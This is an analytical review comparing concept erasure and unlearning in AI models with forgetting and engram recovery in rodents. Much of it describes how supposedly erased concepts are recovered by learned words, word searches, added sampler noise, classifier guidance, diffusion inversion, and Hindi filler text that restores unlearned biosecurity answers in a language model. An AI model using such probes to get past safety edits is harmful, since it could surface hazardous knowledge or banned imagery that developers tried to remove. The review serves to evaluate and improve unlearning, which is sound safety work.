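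This form of renewal does not appear reliably. Two earlier experiments in Bouton's laboratory failed to find it, and in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats responded less in the new room than in the old one. So if a response does not return after one change of room, that is weak evidence that it was deleted. *Experimental renewal in human participants* reports two experiments that produced renewal in people too.

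Bouton and Ricker explain renewal by a difference in how fear and extinction depend on context. Rats that learn a fear in one room usually show all of it in another, but extinction often fails to carry over. In their model, the signal alone activates the original association, while the inhibition requires both the signal and the room where extinction took place. The model also produces spontaneous recovery if the passing of time counts as a change of context.

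A similar asymmetry is plausible in concept erasure. An image model learns about churches from many different captions and pictures, while ESD's edit uses only the concept's name and 1,000 training steps. The edit therefore probably generalises less widely than the knowledge it is meant to cancel.

### Learned words

In 2023, several erasure methods appeared to work well on ordinary tests. Pham, Marshall and colleagues, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), tested whether any input could bring back the erased concepts. They used textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only the embedding of one made-up word, using example pictures of the concept, until prompts containing that word produce similar pictures. These learned words brought back artistic styles and objects, including trucks, from models that no longer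 produced them when prompted by name. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods had failed to remove the concepts.

This result refutes the claim that no input can bring the concept out. It is less certain that the weights still contained the concept, because the learned word came from pictures of it. Researchers originally developed textual inversion to make a model draw things it had no word for, such as one particular toy, so it might also make a model draw churches after erasure had really deleted them.

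### Two models of erasure in image models

Lu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2023 study, wanted to test erasure in ways that do not depend on searching for an input. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painters' styles, generating over 100,000 images. All the edited models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Their distinction between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal corresponds to the two parts of the guidance formula. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the model draws picture $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ for how well the prompt $c$ fits that picture. By Bayes' rule,

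$$\log P(x \mid c) = \log P(x) + \log P(c \mid x) + \text{constant}.$$

A diffusion model's noise predictions show which small change to the noisy picture would make it more probable. The prediction without a prompt corresponds to $P(x)$. The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt corresponds to $P(c \mid x)$, and the guidance formula amplifies this difference.

Guidance-based avoidance changes the second term and leaves $P(x)$ for pictures of churches about the same as before. UCE almost has to work this way, since it edits only the tables that connect the prompt to the picture. Destruction-based removal lowers $P(x)$ for pictures of churches.

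The two models predict different results. If the edit only misdirects the prompt, churches should reappear when anything weakens the prompt's influence on the picture or moves the picture toward a church by other means. If the edit has lowered $P(x)$, such changes should make little difference.

### Five ways of looking for a lost church

**Optimised text.** Two of the searches, textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, work on the prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk can add only real words or word fragments, which gives it much less freedom than an arbitrary embedding would.

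The researchers take a model from which the concept "church" has been erased, give it a photograph of a church with the middle blanked out, and have it fill in the gap. This test doesn't require searching for an input that brings the concept back, but the rest of the photograph already shows the model much of the church.

One way to test for recovery is to give the edited model a partly finished picture. The original model draws the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps, and the edited model draws the rest. After five steps the picture is still mostly noise, although it may already have a rough layout.

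**Added noise.** The model receives the original prompt, with the name of the concept in it, and the program adds more random noise than usual at each step:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = (\tilde{x}_t - \alpha\,\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon.$$

In this simplified form, $\epsilon_D$ is the noise that the network predicts and the program removes, and $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise. The strength $\eta$ normally lies between 0 and 1, and Lu and colleagues tried six values from 1.0 to 1.85. The extra noise moves the half-finished picture away from where the edit steers it. If that brings the picture close to an image of a church, a network that can still draw churches will tend to finish one.

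**Classifier guidance** uses a separate small network trained to estimate, from a noisy picture, whether the erased concept is in it. At every drawing step, the program shifts the picture slightly in the direction that raises this estimate, and the edited model continues from the shifted picture. Lu and colleagues also combined this method with added noise.

The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for six of the seven methods, as the percentage of images in which an image classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised *other* concepts when the prompt asked for them, so higher is better there. RECE is a method related to UCE that calculates which embeddings still evoke the concept after an edit, then edits those away too.

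| Method | Learned word | Searched words | Masked picture | First 5 steps by original model | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Classifier and noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
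| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |

After erasure with ESD-u, the seventh method, the concept reappeared in 31.8% of images with a learned word, 16.6% with searched words and 27.7% with added noise.

The masked picture is the least useful of these probes. All six methods score between 61.7% and 69.1%, including gradient ascent, which resists all the other probes. Most likely, the classifier recognises the church from the uncovered part of the photograph, or the model continues the walls and roof from the edges of the gap. Lu and colleagues cite the recognisable pictures from the task-vector model as a sign of surviving knowledge. However, it is hard to know how much surviving knowledge the probe measures without the score of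 a model that was never trained on churches.

The half-finished picture separates the methods far more clearly. It brings the concept back in over a third of the images from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, and in about 3% or fewer of those from the other three. All six models started from the same kind of picture, so the difference must lie in what each could do with it. Searched words recover little from RECE (7.2%), so a developer who ran only that test might think the concept was gone. Lu and colleagues say that the half-finished picture exposes STEREO as well, but the five-step figure of 3.2% doesn't support this. Any such evidence must come from the ten-step version, in which the original model settles more of the picture before the erased model takes over.

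Added noise recovers less than a learned word does on average. For the concept "church", however, Lu and colleagues show that it recovers the building from UCE and both versions of ESD after both text searches had failed. This is the most informative result for these three models, because random noise contains no information about churches. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models still encode the concept and only steer weakly away from it.

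The concept may return even without the unusual noise. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise while generating an image, the edited models produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With an ordinary sampler that does add noise, at $\eta = 1$, the concept came back in 18.3% of UCE's images, 20.6% of ESD-x's and 13.8% of ESD-u's. Adding the unusual noise then raised UCE's figure by less than four percentage points and ESD-u's by about fourteen. So for UCE, most of the recovery came from a routine setting that many users change without thinking about erasure. This closely resembles renewal, because the user runs the model under different conditions from those in which the developer tested the edit.

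Lu and colleagues also argue that noise should work. If some noisy pictures still lead the edited network towards a church, and random noise can carry the drawing process to any of them, then the chance of getting a church is above zero. The reasoning is correct, but the first premise, that the network still responds to those pictures as it used to, is the point at issue, and the evidence for it is the percentages.

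Combining classifier guidance with noise recovers more than either alone, and brings UCE and ESD-x back to around 75%. With this combination, the concept also appears in a fifth of STEREO's images, whereas no other probe except the masked picture had exceeded 6.3%. The task-vector model reaches 35.1%, compared with only 6.2% when probed with a learned word. Unlike noise, the classifier contains information about churches, so it may be supplying some of what appears in the images.

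Another test is to compare what models draw in place of the erased concept. Lu and colleagues saved each model at several stages of the edit and prompted every copy with the concept's name. Under gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures changed gradually into something similar. Under ESD they changed abruptly and the replacements were more varied, as would be expected if the prompt no longer controlled the picture. Because this test doesn't involve recovering the concept, it adds no outside information about it. However, it only distinguishes kinds of behaviour, and a model whose pictures change gradually may still know a good deal about the concept.

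Lu and colleagues find that most of the methods they tested make the model avoid the concept without destroying it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests erased models with inputs other than text, similarly describes existing methods as mainly disrupting the link between words and pictures. Its tests include inverting an image to its starting noise, which is an even more drastic change of input.

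### Robustness and damage

The methods that resist the probes best also do the most harm to other concepts. Accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 52% after erasure with gradient ascent or STEREO, compared with 75% with UCE. Ranking all seven methods by how well they withstand a learned word gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much they damage other concepts.

This has two possible explanations. The model may use so many of the same weights for churches and for other buildings and scenes that nobody can remove churches without losing some of the rest, in which case deletion unavoidably causes the damage. Or gradient ascent may leave the model drawing badly in general, so that the classifier fails to find churches in its pictures for the same reason that it often fails to find anything else. In that case, the fact that churches don't reappear would not show that the concept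 had been deleted.

If general damage were the whole explanation, the concept's recovery should fall roughly in proportion to the accuracy on other concepts. From UCE to gradient ascent, that accuracy falls by about 30%, while recovery by a learned word falls by 99% and recovery from a half-finished picture by 97%. General damage therefore can't account for most of the difference. This doesn't show that gradient ascent deleted the concept. The edit may have damaged churches and related concepts just enough to make them unrecognisable while leaving much of the information in place, because drawing is demanding enough that a network can fail at it with most of the necessary knowledge intact.

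### Language models

A language model's context is easier to change, because anyone can add text around a question. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from a biosecurity benchmark, so guessing gives 25%.

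The researchers varied the questions in about ten ways. They turned them into conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put worked examples or irrelevant filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before them. They looked in three places where an answer might show: the model's written reply, the scores (logits) it gives the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" before it writes anything, and its internal representations at each layer. They checked the logits because a model that refuses to answer, or answers in gibberish, could still give the right letter the highest score. For the internal representations, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the right answer at each layer.

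Unmodified Zephyr answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU or ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), it scored about 30%, but for different reasons. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a single letter, as the test required, and Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses. About 40% of the single-letter replies were correct, well above chance. The ELM model gave a single-letter reply 90% of the time and was usually wrong.

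Most of the rewordings had little effect, but Hindi filler text raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, restoring about three quarters of what the edit had removed. The filler was unrelated to the questions and had not been produced by a search, so it can't have supplied the answers. It also gave no comparable help to models edited with the other methods. ELM showed some recovery in all three model families. This means that ELM left the knowledge in the weights and blocked it only in some contexts. Nobody knows why Hindi has this effect. Jang and colleagues suggest studying how the model splits the text into tokens.

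The other seven methods resisted all the rewordings. RMU, PB&J and Representation Rerouting also kept roughly their original scores on a short test of general knowledge. Scores on that test fell for TAR, gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set), Representation Noising and a version of RMU with extra adversarial training, so some of their resistance may be ordinary loss of ability. The logits gave much the same results as the written replies, which suggests that the models weren't computing the right letter and then leaving it out of their replies.

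Jang and colleagues describe the removal by RMU and TAR as robust, and report that the linear classifier found no useful information in any layer of the RMU model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because RMU gives all texts on the subject nearly the same representation. A classifier that reads those representations should find nothing, even if the answers are still in the weights. The classifier did miss knowledge in the ELM model, where it found little with the plain questions but a great deal when Hindi text was placed before them. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the representations contained it only in the right context.

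Ren and colleagues list RMU among the methods that aim only to suppress a concept, yet it withstood the prompts at least as well as gradient difference, which aims to remove the concept. A block can be robust if it responds to a whole subject rather than a particular phrasing. Resistance to rewording therefore doesn't show whether a method has removed a concept or only suppressed it, though a failure to resist, like ELM's, shows that the concept was only suppressed.

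### When the input supplies the answer

A learned word is a set of numbers that a computer has tuned until the model gives the desired output, so the word itself may have supplied the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on language models in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, and their results seriously weaken the case for such probes.

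A soft token is an embedding that can take any values, rather than one from the fixed list used for ordinary tokens, so it need not correspond to a word. A soft-token test adds a few soft tokens to a question and adjusts their values by gradient descent until the model produces a chosen sentence. The tester must already have that sentence, because gradient descent needs it as a target.

Chen and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors, to measure how many soft tokens it took to make a model state facts about them. If unlearning had worked, an unlearned model should need more soft tokens than the model trained on the biographies. With Llama 2, the trained model needed 2.95 on average. Models unlearned with seven methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, averaged between 3.06 and 3.40. The original Llama 2, which had never seen the biographies, needed 3.07. None of the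 differences came close to statistical significance, and the results for Llama 3 were similar. With a longer search, one or two soft tokens were enough to produce every answer in every model.

The probe appeared to recover facts about invented people from a model that could not have learned them. Chen and colleagues then used it on strings of random characters, which the model could not have learned from training text either. A single soft token made the model output 150 chosen characters, and ten made it output more than 400.

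This is possible because a soft token has ample room for the whole string. Chen and colleagues drew each character at random from 94 possibilities, so each carries about 6.6 bits of information (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), and 150 characters carry about 980 bits. A soft token in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers, each of which takes up many bits. The search writes the text into the input in a form that the model can decode, and the weights need to contain only a general ability to turn inputs into text.

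The experiment doesn't show that the seven methods worked. Chen and colleagues note that most of the methods had already failed against simple paraphrases. Their measure is also coarse because the program doubles the number of soft tokens whenever it fails, and the numbers vary so much between questions that the standard deviation is larger than the mean. A finer measure, such as how many search steps each model needs, might reveal a difference that this one missed. But the success of a soft-token search is not, by itself, evidence of surviving knowledge.

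The objection applies less to searches over real words, because their prompts can hold much less information. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token, so ten tokens carry at most 150 bits, enough for about 23 random characters. That is too little to encode a long passage that the model had never seen, but it is easily enough for a short fact. Picking an author's birthplace from a list of likely cities takes only a few bits, and a search that aims for that name may find words that suggest it. Recovering a long verbatim passage with a short prompt is therefore much better evidence that the model kept the erased material than recovering a single correct name.

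The objection seems weaker against learned words in image models than against soft tokens. A learned word has to produce churches from many different starting noises, so it can't just encode one picture. And when Lu and colleagues applied textual inversion to the gradient-ascent model, it worked in only 0.6% of images. If a learned word could put a church into any network, it should have done better there. This somewhat supports reading UCE's 71.2% as a sign of surviving knowledge, though the gradient-ascent model is damaged and may respond poorly to any input.

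Searches that choose the starting noise are more likely to supply the concept themselves instead of recovering it from the model, because the noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture. *TINA+* (2026) reports that an unconstrained search over the noise made even an untrained, randomly initialised network appear to reproduce a concept.

The objection doesn't apply to probes that give the model no information about the concept, such as Hindi filler, added noise or a change of sampler. Lu and colleagues did search over six noise levels, but choosing one of six supplies less than three bits of information, which is too little to describe a church. The objection also doesn't apply to hand-written paraphrases that don't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues found that such paraphrases, in a chat format, recovered all the supposedly unlearned facts from a well-known model trained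 to forget Harry Potter. That result is better evidence of suppression than any result from soft tokens.

The half-finished picture may give the erased model part of the concept, because the original model drew the first five steps and these may already contain the outline of a church. The difference between UCE's 42.7% and gradient ascent's 1.1% is still informative, because both models started from the same kind of outline. The masked photograph and the classifier supply far more of the concept, so their scores mean little except in comparison with another model's.

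The obvious control is a network that never learned the concept, like Bouton and Peck's rats that never had the tone and the food together. Chen and colleagues already had one in the original Llama 2, which could not have read about TOFU's fictional authors. No such model exists for churches in Stable Diffusion, and nobody is likely to use 150,000 hours of processor time to train one just for this comparison. It would be more practical to train a smaller image model twice on the same pictures, once with the churches and once without. The tests with the masked photograph and the classifier could then be run on both versions, and only the difference between their results would count as memory.

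## Reactivating a memory without its usual cue

A cue such as a tone, a room or a prompt can bring back a memory only if the connection between the cue and the memory still works. If a change of context fails to revive a memory, the memory may be gone, or it may remain with its connection to the cue broken. In mice, neuroscientists can bypass the cue by labelling the neurons that are active during learning and later activating them with light. The closest equivalent in an image model is to leave the prompt empty and choose the noise the model starts from. Both methods supply an input that could itself produce what looks like the memory, so the results mean little without a comparison to a brain or network that received the same treatment but never had the memory.

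### Labelling the neurons

In 1904 Richard Semon proposed that an experience leaves a lasting change in particular neurons, which he called an engram, and that reactivating those neurons brings the memory back. *United states of amnesia* (Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan, 2018) describes how researchers now find these engram cells. A neuron that has just been very active switches on the gene *c-fos*. The researchers add two genes to the mouse. The first switches on along with *c-fos* and makes a protein that activates the second, which makes channelrhodopsin, a channel that causes the neuron to fire in blue light. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the mouse's food, stops that protein from activating the second gene. The researchers remove the drug about a day before training and restore it afterwards, so only neurons that are active in between make the channel. An optical fibre then delivers light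 to these neurons, often in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.

The label will also mark some neurons that were active that day for other reasons, but it still works in healthy animals. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, lists an experiment in which switching on neurons labelled during fear learning was enough to trigger recall.

### Three kinds of forgetting

In 2015, Ryan and others in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT tried the method on mice with amnesia. They shocked mice in a box and immediately injected them with either salt water or anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, which were thought to be necessary for lasting memories. The next day, the mice given anisomycin froze much less in that box than the others did. A day later, every mouse spent 12 minutes in a different box while the light went on and off every three minutes.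 Neither group froze with the light off, but both froze equally with it on. Back in the original box on the third day, the drugged mice still showed little fear.

Light might make any mouse freeze if it disturbs the hippocampus enough. To check this, the researchers labelled neurons in mice that explored the box without receiving shocks, then shone the same light on the same kind of cells. These mice did not freeze. This group had only eight mice, four for each injection, but later experiments repeated the control. In another group, the researchers silenced CA1, a part of the hippocampus further along the pathway, during training, so that the memory never formed properly. Light did not produce fear in those mice either.

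Ryan's laboratory then studied ordinary forgetting. Mice, like people, lose most memories of infancy. Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, shocked 17-day-old mice in a box. The mice froze there the next day, but after eight days they froze no more than mice that had never been shocked. Mice trained as adults remembered at both times. The researchers gave another group of infant mice an injection two hours after training to make the label permanent, then waited until the mice were adults, at day 63. Shining light on the labelled neurons then made the mice freeze in an unfamiliar box. Mice that had explored the first box without shocks had just as many labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus, but the light did not make them freeze.

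The light activated about the same number of hippocampal neurons in both groups, but in the mice that had received shocks it activated more neurons in the amygdala, a region central to fear. The difference must therefore come from the hippocampal neurons' connections or from changes further along the pathway.

These mice froze only while the light was on. To bring back their fear of the original box, Power and colleagues switched on the neurons labelled in that box while shocking the adult mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the original box but not in a third one. This shows that the memory of the box had survived from infancy. It is weaker evidence about the old fear, because the new shocks taught the fear again.

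Sleep deprivation causes a third kind of forgetting, here of a memory that involved no shocks. A male mouse spends more time with a stranger than with its cagemate, but if it meets the same stranger again a day later, it explores the two about equally. Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, kept mice awake for six hours after the first meeting. The next day, these mice treated the animal they had met as a stranger. But they explored both animals equally if, 5 to 10 minutes before the test, the researchers used light to switch on the neurons labelled during the first meeting. Light had no such effect on mice whose labelled neurons had a red marker but no channelrhodopsin. Each group had 9 to 12 mice.

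Equal exploration is a weak sign of memory, because anything that made the mice less curious could produce it. In a further experiment that addresses this problem, twelve mice per group met two strangers, 48 hours apart, and lost sleep after both meetings. The researchers labelled neurons for the first meeting in one group and for the second in the other. After stimulation with light, each group spent more time with the stranger from the *unlabelled* meeting. A general effect of light on curiosity or alertness would have changed their behaviour towards both strangers. The light restored the memory of one meeting and left the other forgotten, although about 30% of the neurons labelled for one meeting were also labelled for the other in a related experiment.

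The recovery also lasted. Mice that received light three days after the meeting still recognised the other animal on day five. Sarma and colleagues also report recognition on day six, but those mice had met the same animal again in an earlier test, which may have helped.

### What the light adds

Tonegawa's laboratory concluded that the drug had damaged only the memory's retrieval, not its storage. In normal mice, the labelled neurons had stronger synapses (the connections between neurons) and more spines (the small outgrowths that receive those connections) than their unlabelled neighbours, but in amnesic mice they did not. With or without the drug, the labelled neurons remained preferentially connected to labelled neurons in the next region. On this view, the pattern of connections stores the memory, and stronger synapses let natural cues reach it. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017),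 from the same laboratory, called such cells silent engrams. Blocking their connections to the labelled neurons downstream prevented recall by light.

One objection is that the researchers marked the neurons while the memory was forming, so the marks themselves record which neurons took part. A mouse that had lost every link between the box and those neurons would still freeze when light made them fire. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* offers a compatible interpretation of the 2015 result, that strengthened synapses aren't crucial for recall as long as light can activate the proper set of cells.

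The results from the mice that received no shocks limit this objection. These mice had an equally good record of which neurons were active in the box, but activating those neurons with light produced no fear. So the light replaces the link from the box to the neurons, but the brain has to supply the link from the neurons to fear. The 2015 experiment shows that the link to fear survived the drug, but not whether the link from the box did.

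For that, we need a treatment that contains no record of the memory and relies on the ordinary cue to trigger recall. Sarma and colleagues tested one such treatment in sleep-deprived mice, an injection of roflumilast, an approved drug that prevents the breakdown of a signalling molecule in cells. Given 30 minutes before the test, it restored their recognition of a mouse they had met, even five days after the meeting. The drug can't contain any information about which mouse they had met, so the brain must have kept both the memory and some route to it. Like the Hindi filler text that restored a language model's answers, the drug provides better evidence of suppression than a more elaborate intervention would.

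Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, agree with Tonegawa's laboratory that the memory survives anisomycin, but they dispute why the animal can't retrieve it. They rely on a similar result, in which animals with amnesia from a drug that blocks protein synthesis can remember again if they receive the same drug shortly before the test. The second dose doesn't supply the growth that the first prevented, so missing growth can't be why retrieval fails. They suggest instead that the drug puts the animal in an unusual internal state while the memory is still active, and that this state becomes one of the memory's cues. The animal then forgets until the state returns. Amnesia would then be a kind of renewal in which the context is the drugged state rather than the room.

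Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio also point out that the drug causes amnesia if an animal receives it after recalling a fear learned earlier. The growth should already have happened by then, and they think the drug is unlikely to undo it. This argument is less convincing, because anyone who believes in reconsolidation would expect recall to make a memory's synapses changeable again.

Other explanations accept the growth but give it a different role. *Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall* models a circuit in which the cue's signal also excites neurons that inhibit its target, so a natural cue may be too weak to activate the target while light still can. Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient*, depart further from the MIT view, holding that fear of a place requires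 the strengthened synapses themselves. A 2026 review, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, warns that light also changes the activity of unlabelled neurons nearby, so the engram cells may not explain the whole recovery. The experiment with two strangers partly addresses this concern, since a diffuse effect would be unlikely to favour one of them.

The test is useful only if light sometimes fails to bring a memory back. Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, found such a case. They shocked mice and then injected nine with salt water, eight with anisomycin and seven with a mixture of anisomycin and cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis at a different point. When they shone light on the labelled neurons' connections in the amygdala, the mice given salt water or anisomycin alone froze, as in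 2015, but those given both drugs did not.

Kim and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier finding that a single dose of anisomycin stops synapses between engram cells from growing larger but mostly lets them form. Blocking protein synthesis for six hours prevented both growth and formation, and light could no longer trigger recall. The mixture may do the same, though they did not test this directly. So the 2015 mice may have kept their memory because the drug was too weak to prevent its storage.

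A failure to recover a memory with light is harder to interpret than a success. The label is made of new protein, so a drug that blocks protein synthesis strongly enough could leave fewer labelled neurons to stimulate. Tonegawa's laboratory had counted the labelled neurons and found that anisomycin alone did not reduce their number. The result can also depend on the pulse rate. In another part of the hippocampus, Power and colleagues recovered the infant memory with 4 pulses of light a second but not with 20.

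### Running a diffusion model backwards

With a deterministic sampler, an image model turns each starting noise into exactly one picture. Diffusion inversion starts with a picture and searches for a starting noise from which the model would generate it. If an edited model can rebuild a picture of a church from such a noise, it may still have what it needs to draw churches, regardless of how it responds to the word "church".

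Let $x_0$ be the finished picture in compressed form and $x_T$ the starting noise. One step back towards the noise is

$$x_t = a_t\,x_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon(x_t, t),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers and $\epsilon$ is the network's noise prediction. The difficulty is that $x_t$ appears on both sides, because the network has to look at the noisier picture before anyone has calculated it. The simplest method shows the network $x_{t-1}$ instead. The error is small at each step but builds up over 50 steps. More accurate methods guess $x_t$, compute the right-hand side, and adjust the guess until the two sides agree.

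Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, applied one of these methods to models edited with nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE. They used six concepts, though they didn't test every erasure method on all six: churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench (a fish), Van Gogh's style and nudity. They reasoned that if a model had really lost a concept, no reasonably probable starting noise should produce a good picture of it.

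The rebuilt pictures closely matched the originals. Rusanovsky and colleagues measure quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the two pixel by pixel, and count 25 decibels or more as high quality. At 25 decibels, the typical error is about 6% of the full range of brightness. Churches and Van Gogh pictures scored lowest, probably because bricks and brushstrokes are hard to reproduce exactly. The score therefore depends on texture as well as on anything the model retains of the concept.

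To judge whether a starting noise was probable, they calculated its negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable noise:

$$-\log p(x_T) = \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_T\|^2.$$

$D$ is the number of values in the noise, which is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion, and $\|x_T\|^2$ is the sum of their squares, also called the energy. Ordinary random noise has an average score of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91.

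These scores are hard to interpret alone, so Rusanovsky and colleagues turned them into a ratio. $E$ is a set of pictures of the erased concept, $R$ a reference set of ordinary photographs without it, and $N$ random noise:

$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E, N)}{\text{EMD}(R, N)}.$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one set of scores must be shifted to match another. A ratio near 1 means that the noise from which the model produces the erased pictures is about as probable as the noise for any other photograph. A model that had forgotten the concept should have a high ratio. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many edited models had about the same ratio as the unedited one, and some had ratios below 1.

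In the paper's illustration, where the ratio is 2.49, random noise averages 23,200, the reference pictures 24,900 and the erased pictures 25,900. The reference pictures are therefore 1,700 above the noise and the erased pictures 2,700 above it. Dividing the larger gap by the smaller gives about 2.5 only if both are squared first, so the distance appears to be a squared one. For an imagined model that had forgotten properly, with a ratio of 43, the erased pictures average 34,400.

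The noise is "likely" only in a relative sense. For one model edited with EraseDiff, the erased pictures averaged 24,400 and the ordinary photographs 24,900. Both are more than ten standard deviations from random noise, so the program would almost never draw such noise by chance. The formula also can't detect structure, because everything in it except the energy is constant. A starting noise containing the outline of a church would count as probable if its energy were right.

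Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many different starting noises for the same picture, using ten unrelated photographs as starting points for each of five pictures per concept. In one case, these noises lay at an average distance of 152 from the original noise, with a standard deviation of less than 3, an arrangement they describe as a sphere. This regularity probably results from the 16,384 dimensions, since independent deviations of similar size nearly always lie at similar distances in a space that large. The number of noises matters in practice because a developer who blocked one of them would leave the others.

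### The untrained network

Rusanovsky and colleagues raise a doubt about their own method. They cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The model roughly reconstructed the scrambled picture, at 15 decibels, although it had never been trained to draw scrambled churches. They answer that the shuffled picture needed less probable noise and was reconstructed less accurately, so the measures detected a problem. But the result suggests that inversion may make a network produce a picture even when it has no memory of anything like it.

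*TINA+* tests that possibility using an untrained network with random weights as a control. The researchers inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, then used a classifier to check whether the rebuilt pictures still showed the target. With simple inversion, 48% of the Van Gogh pictures and 86% of the Taylor Swift ones did. TINA, the researchers' earlier and more accurate inversion method, made these false results slightly more common, at 60% and 88%.

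A simple case suggests how this can happen. If an untrained network predicts almost no noise, each step backwards makes the photograph fainter, because $a_t$ is a little below 1. The "starting noise" is then a very faint copy of the photograph. The drawing process reverses the arithmetic and restores the copy to full strength, so all the information about Taylor Swift comes from the photograph.

A faint copy has much too little energy, which is how *TINA+* detects it. When a program adds noise to a picture in the normal way, the expected energy at step $t$ is

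$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\|x_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0. The energy should therefore move from that of the picture to about 16,384. In the untrained network, it moved in the opposite direction. *TINA+* calculates how many standard deviations $r_t$ the actual energy lies above or below $m_t$, and adds a penalty to the search,

$$\max(0,\,-r_t - 10)^2,$$

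which applies only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. At the end of the process, that allows a shortfall of about 11%. The method also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the formula is unreliable, by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. This step alone still left false results for 28% of the Van Gogh pictures and 60% of the Taylor Swift ones. With the penalty as well, both figures fell to 0%.

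The researchers then applied the method, always with an empty prompt, to models edited with twelve erasure methods. They tested eight of these on each of objects, Van Gogh's style and nudity, and two on celebrities' faces. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, with results from UnlearnDiffAtk's word search for comparison.

| Model | Church, searched words | Church, *TINA+* | Van Gogh, searched words | Van Gogh, *TINA+* |
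|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 94% | 90% | 88% | 74% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 98% | 92% | 56% | 70% |
| ESD | 66% | 90% | 32% | 60% |
| SalUn | 68% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 50% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 92% | 2% | 68% |
| Scissorhands | 4% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| STEREO | 10% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
| Untrained network | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0% |

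SPM trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights alone, so its churches are certainly still there, and *TINA+* recovers them in 90% of cases. Every other method except STEREO scores between 90% and 94% for churches, and so looks the same on this test as a model that has deleted nothing. This includes Scissorhands and AdvUnlearn, which searched words hardly affect. STEREO scores 12 to 28 points below SPM for Van Gogh and for each of the four objects tested. It may have removed something, or it may just make the model draw worse in general, since it also does considerable damage to other concepts. *TINA+* also recovered 42 of 50 parachutes when ESD was applied to PixArt, an image model with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion, although the ordinary prompt produced none.

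With the energy penalty, the untrained network scores far below the edited models. It scores 0% for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift, while the edited models score between 46% and 74% for Van Gogh, and ESD and STEREO score 96% and 94% for Taylor Swift. Without the penalty, TINA scores 60% on the untrained network, the same rate *TINA+* found for Van Gogh after ESD, so the comparison would have been uninformative.

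There are two reasons to be careful with the 0%. The researchers designed the penalty to counter the specific shortcut that the untrained network uses, so the 0% is partly a result of that design. More importantly, an untrained network can't draw anything, whereas the mice that received no shocks had normal brains that lacked only a single memory. The equivalent for churches would be a model that can draw castles, temples and brick walls but has never seen a church. Such a model might well rebuild a photograph of a church from noise with the right energy, using what it learned about walls and windows. If it scored 20%, the edited models' 90% would be strong evidence that they retain the concept of a church, but if it scored 85%, the table would be very weak evidence of this.

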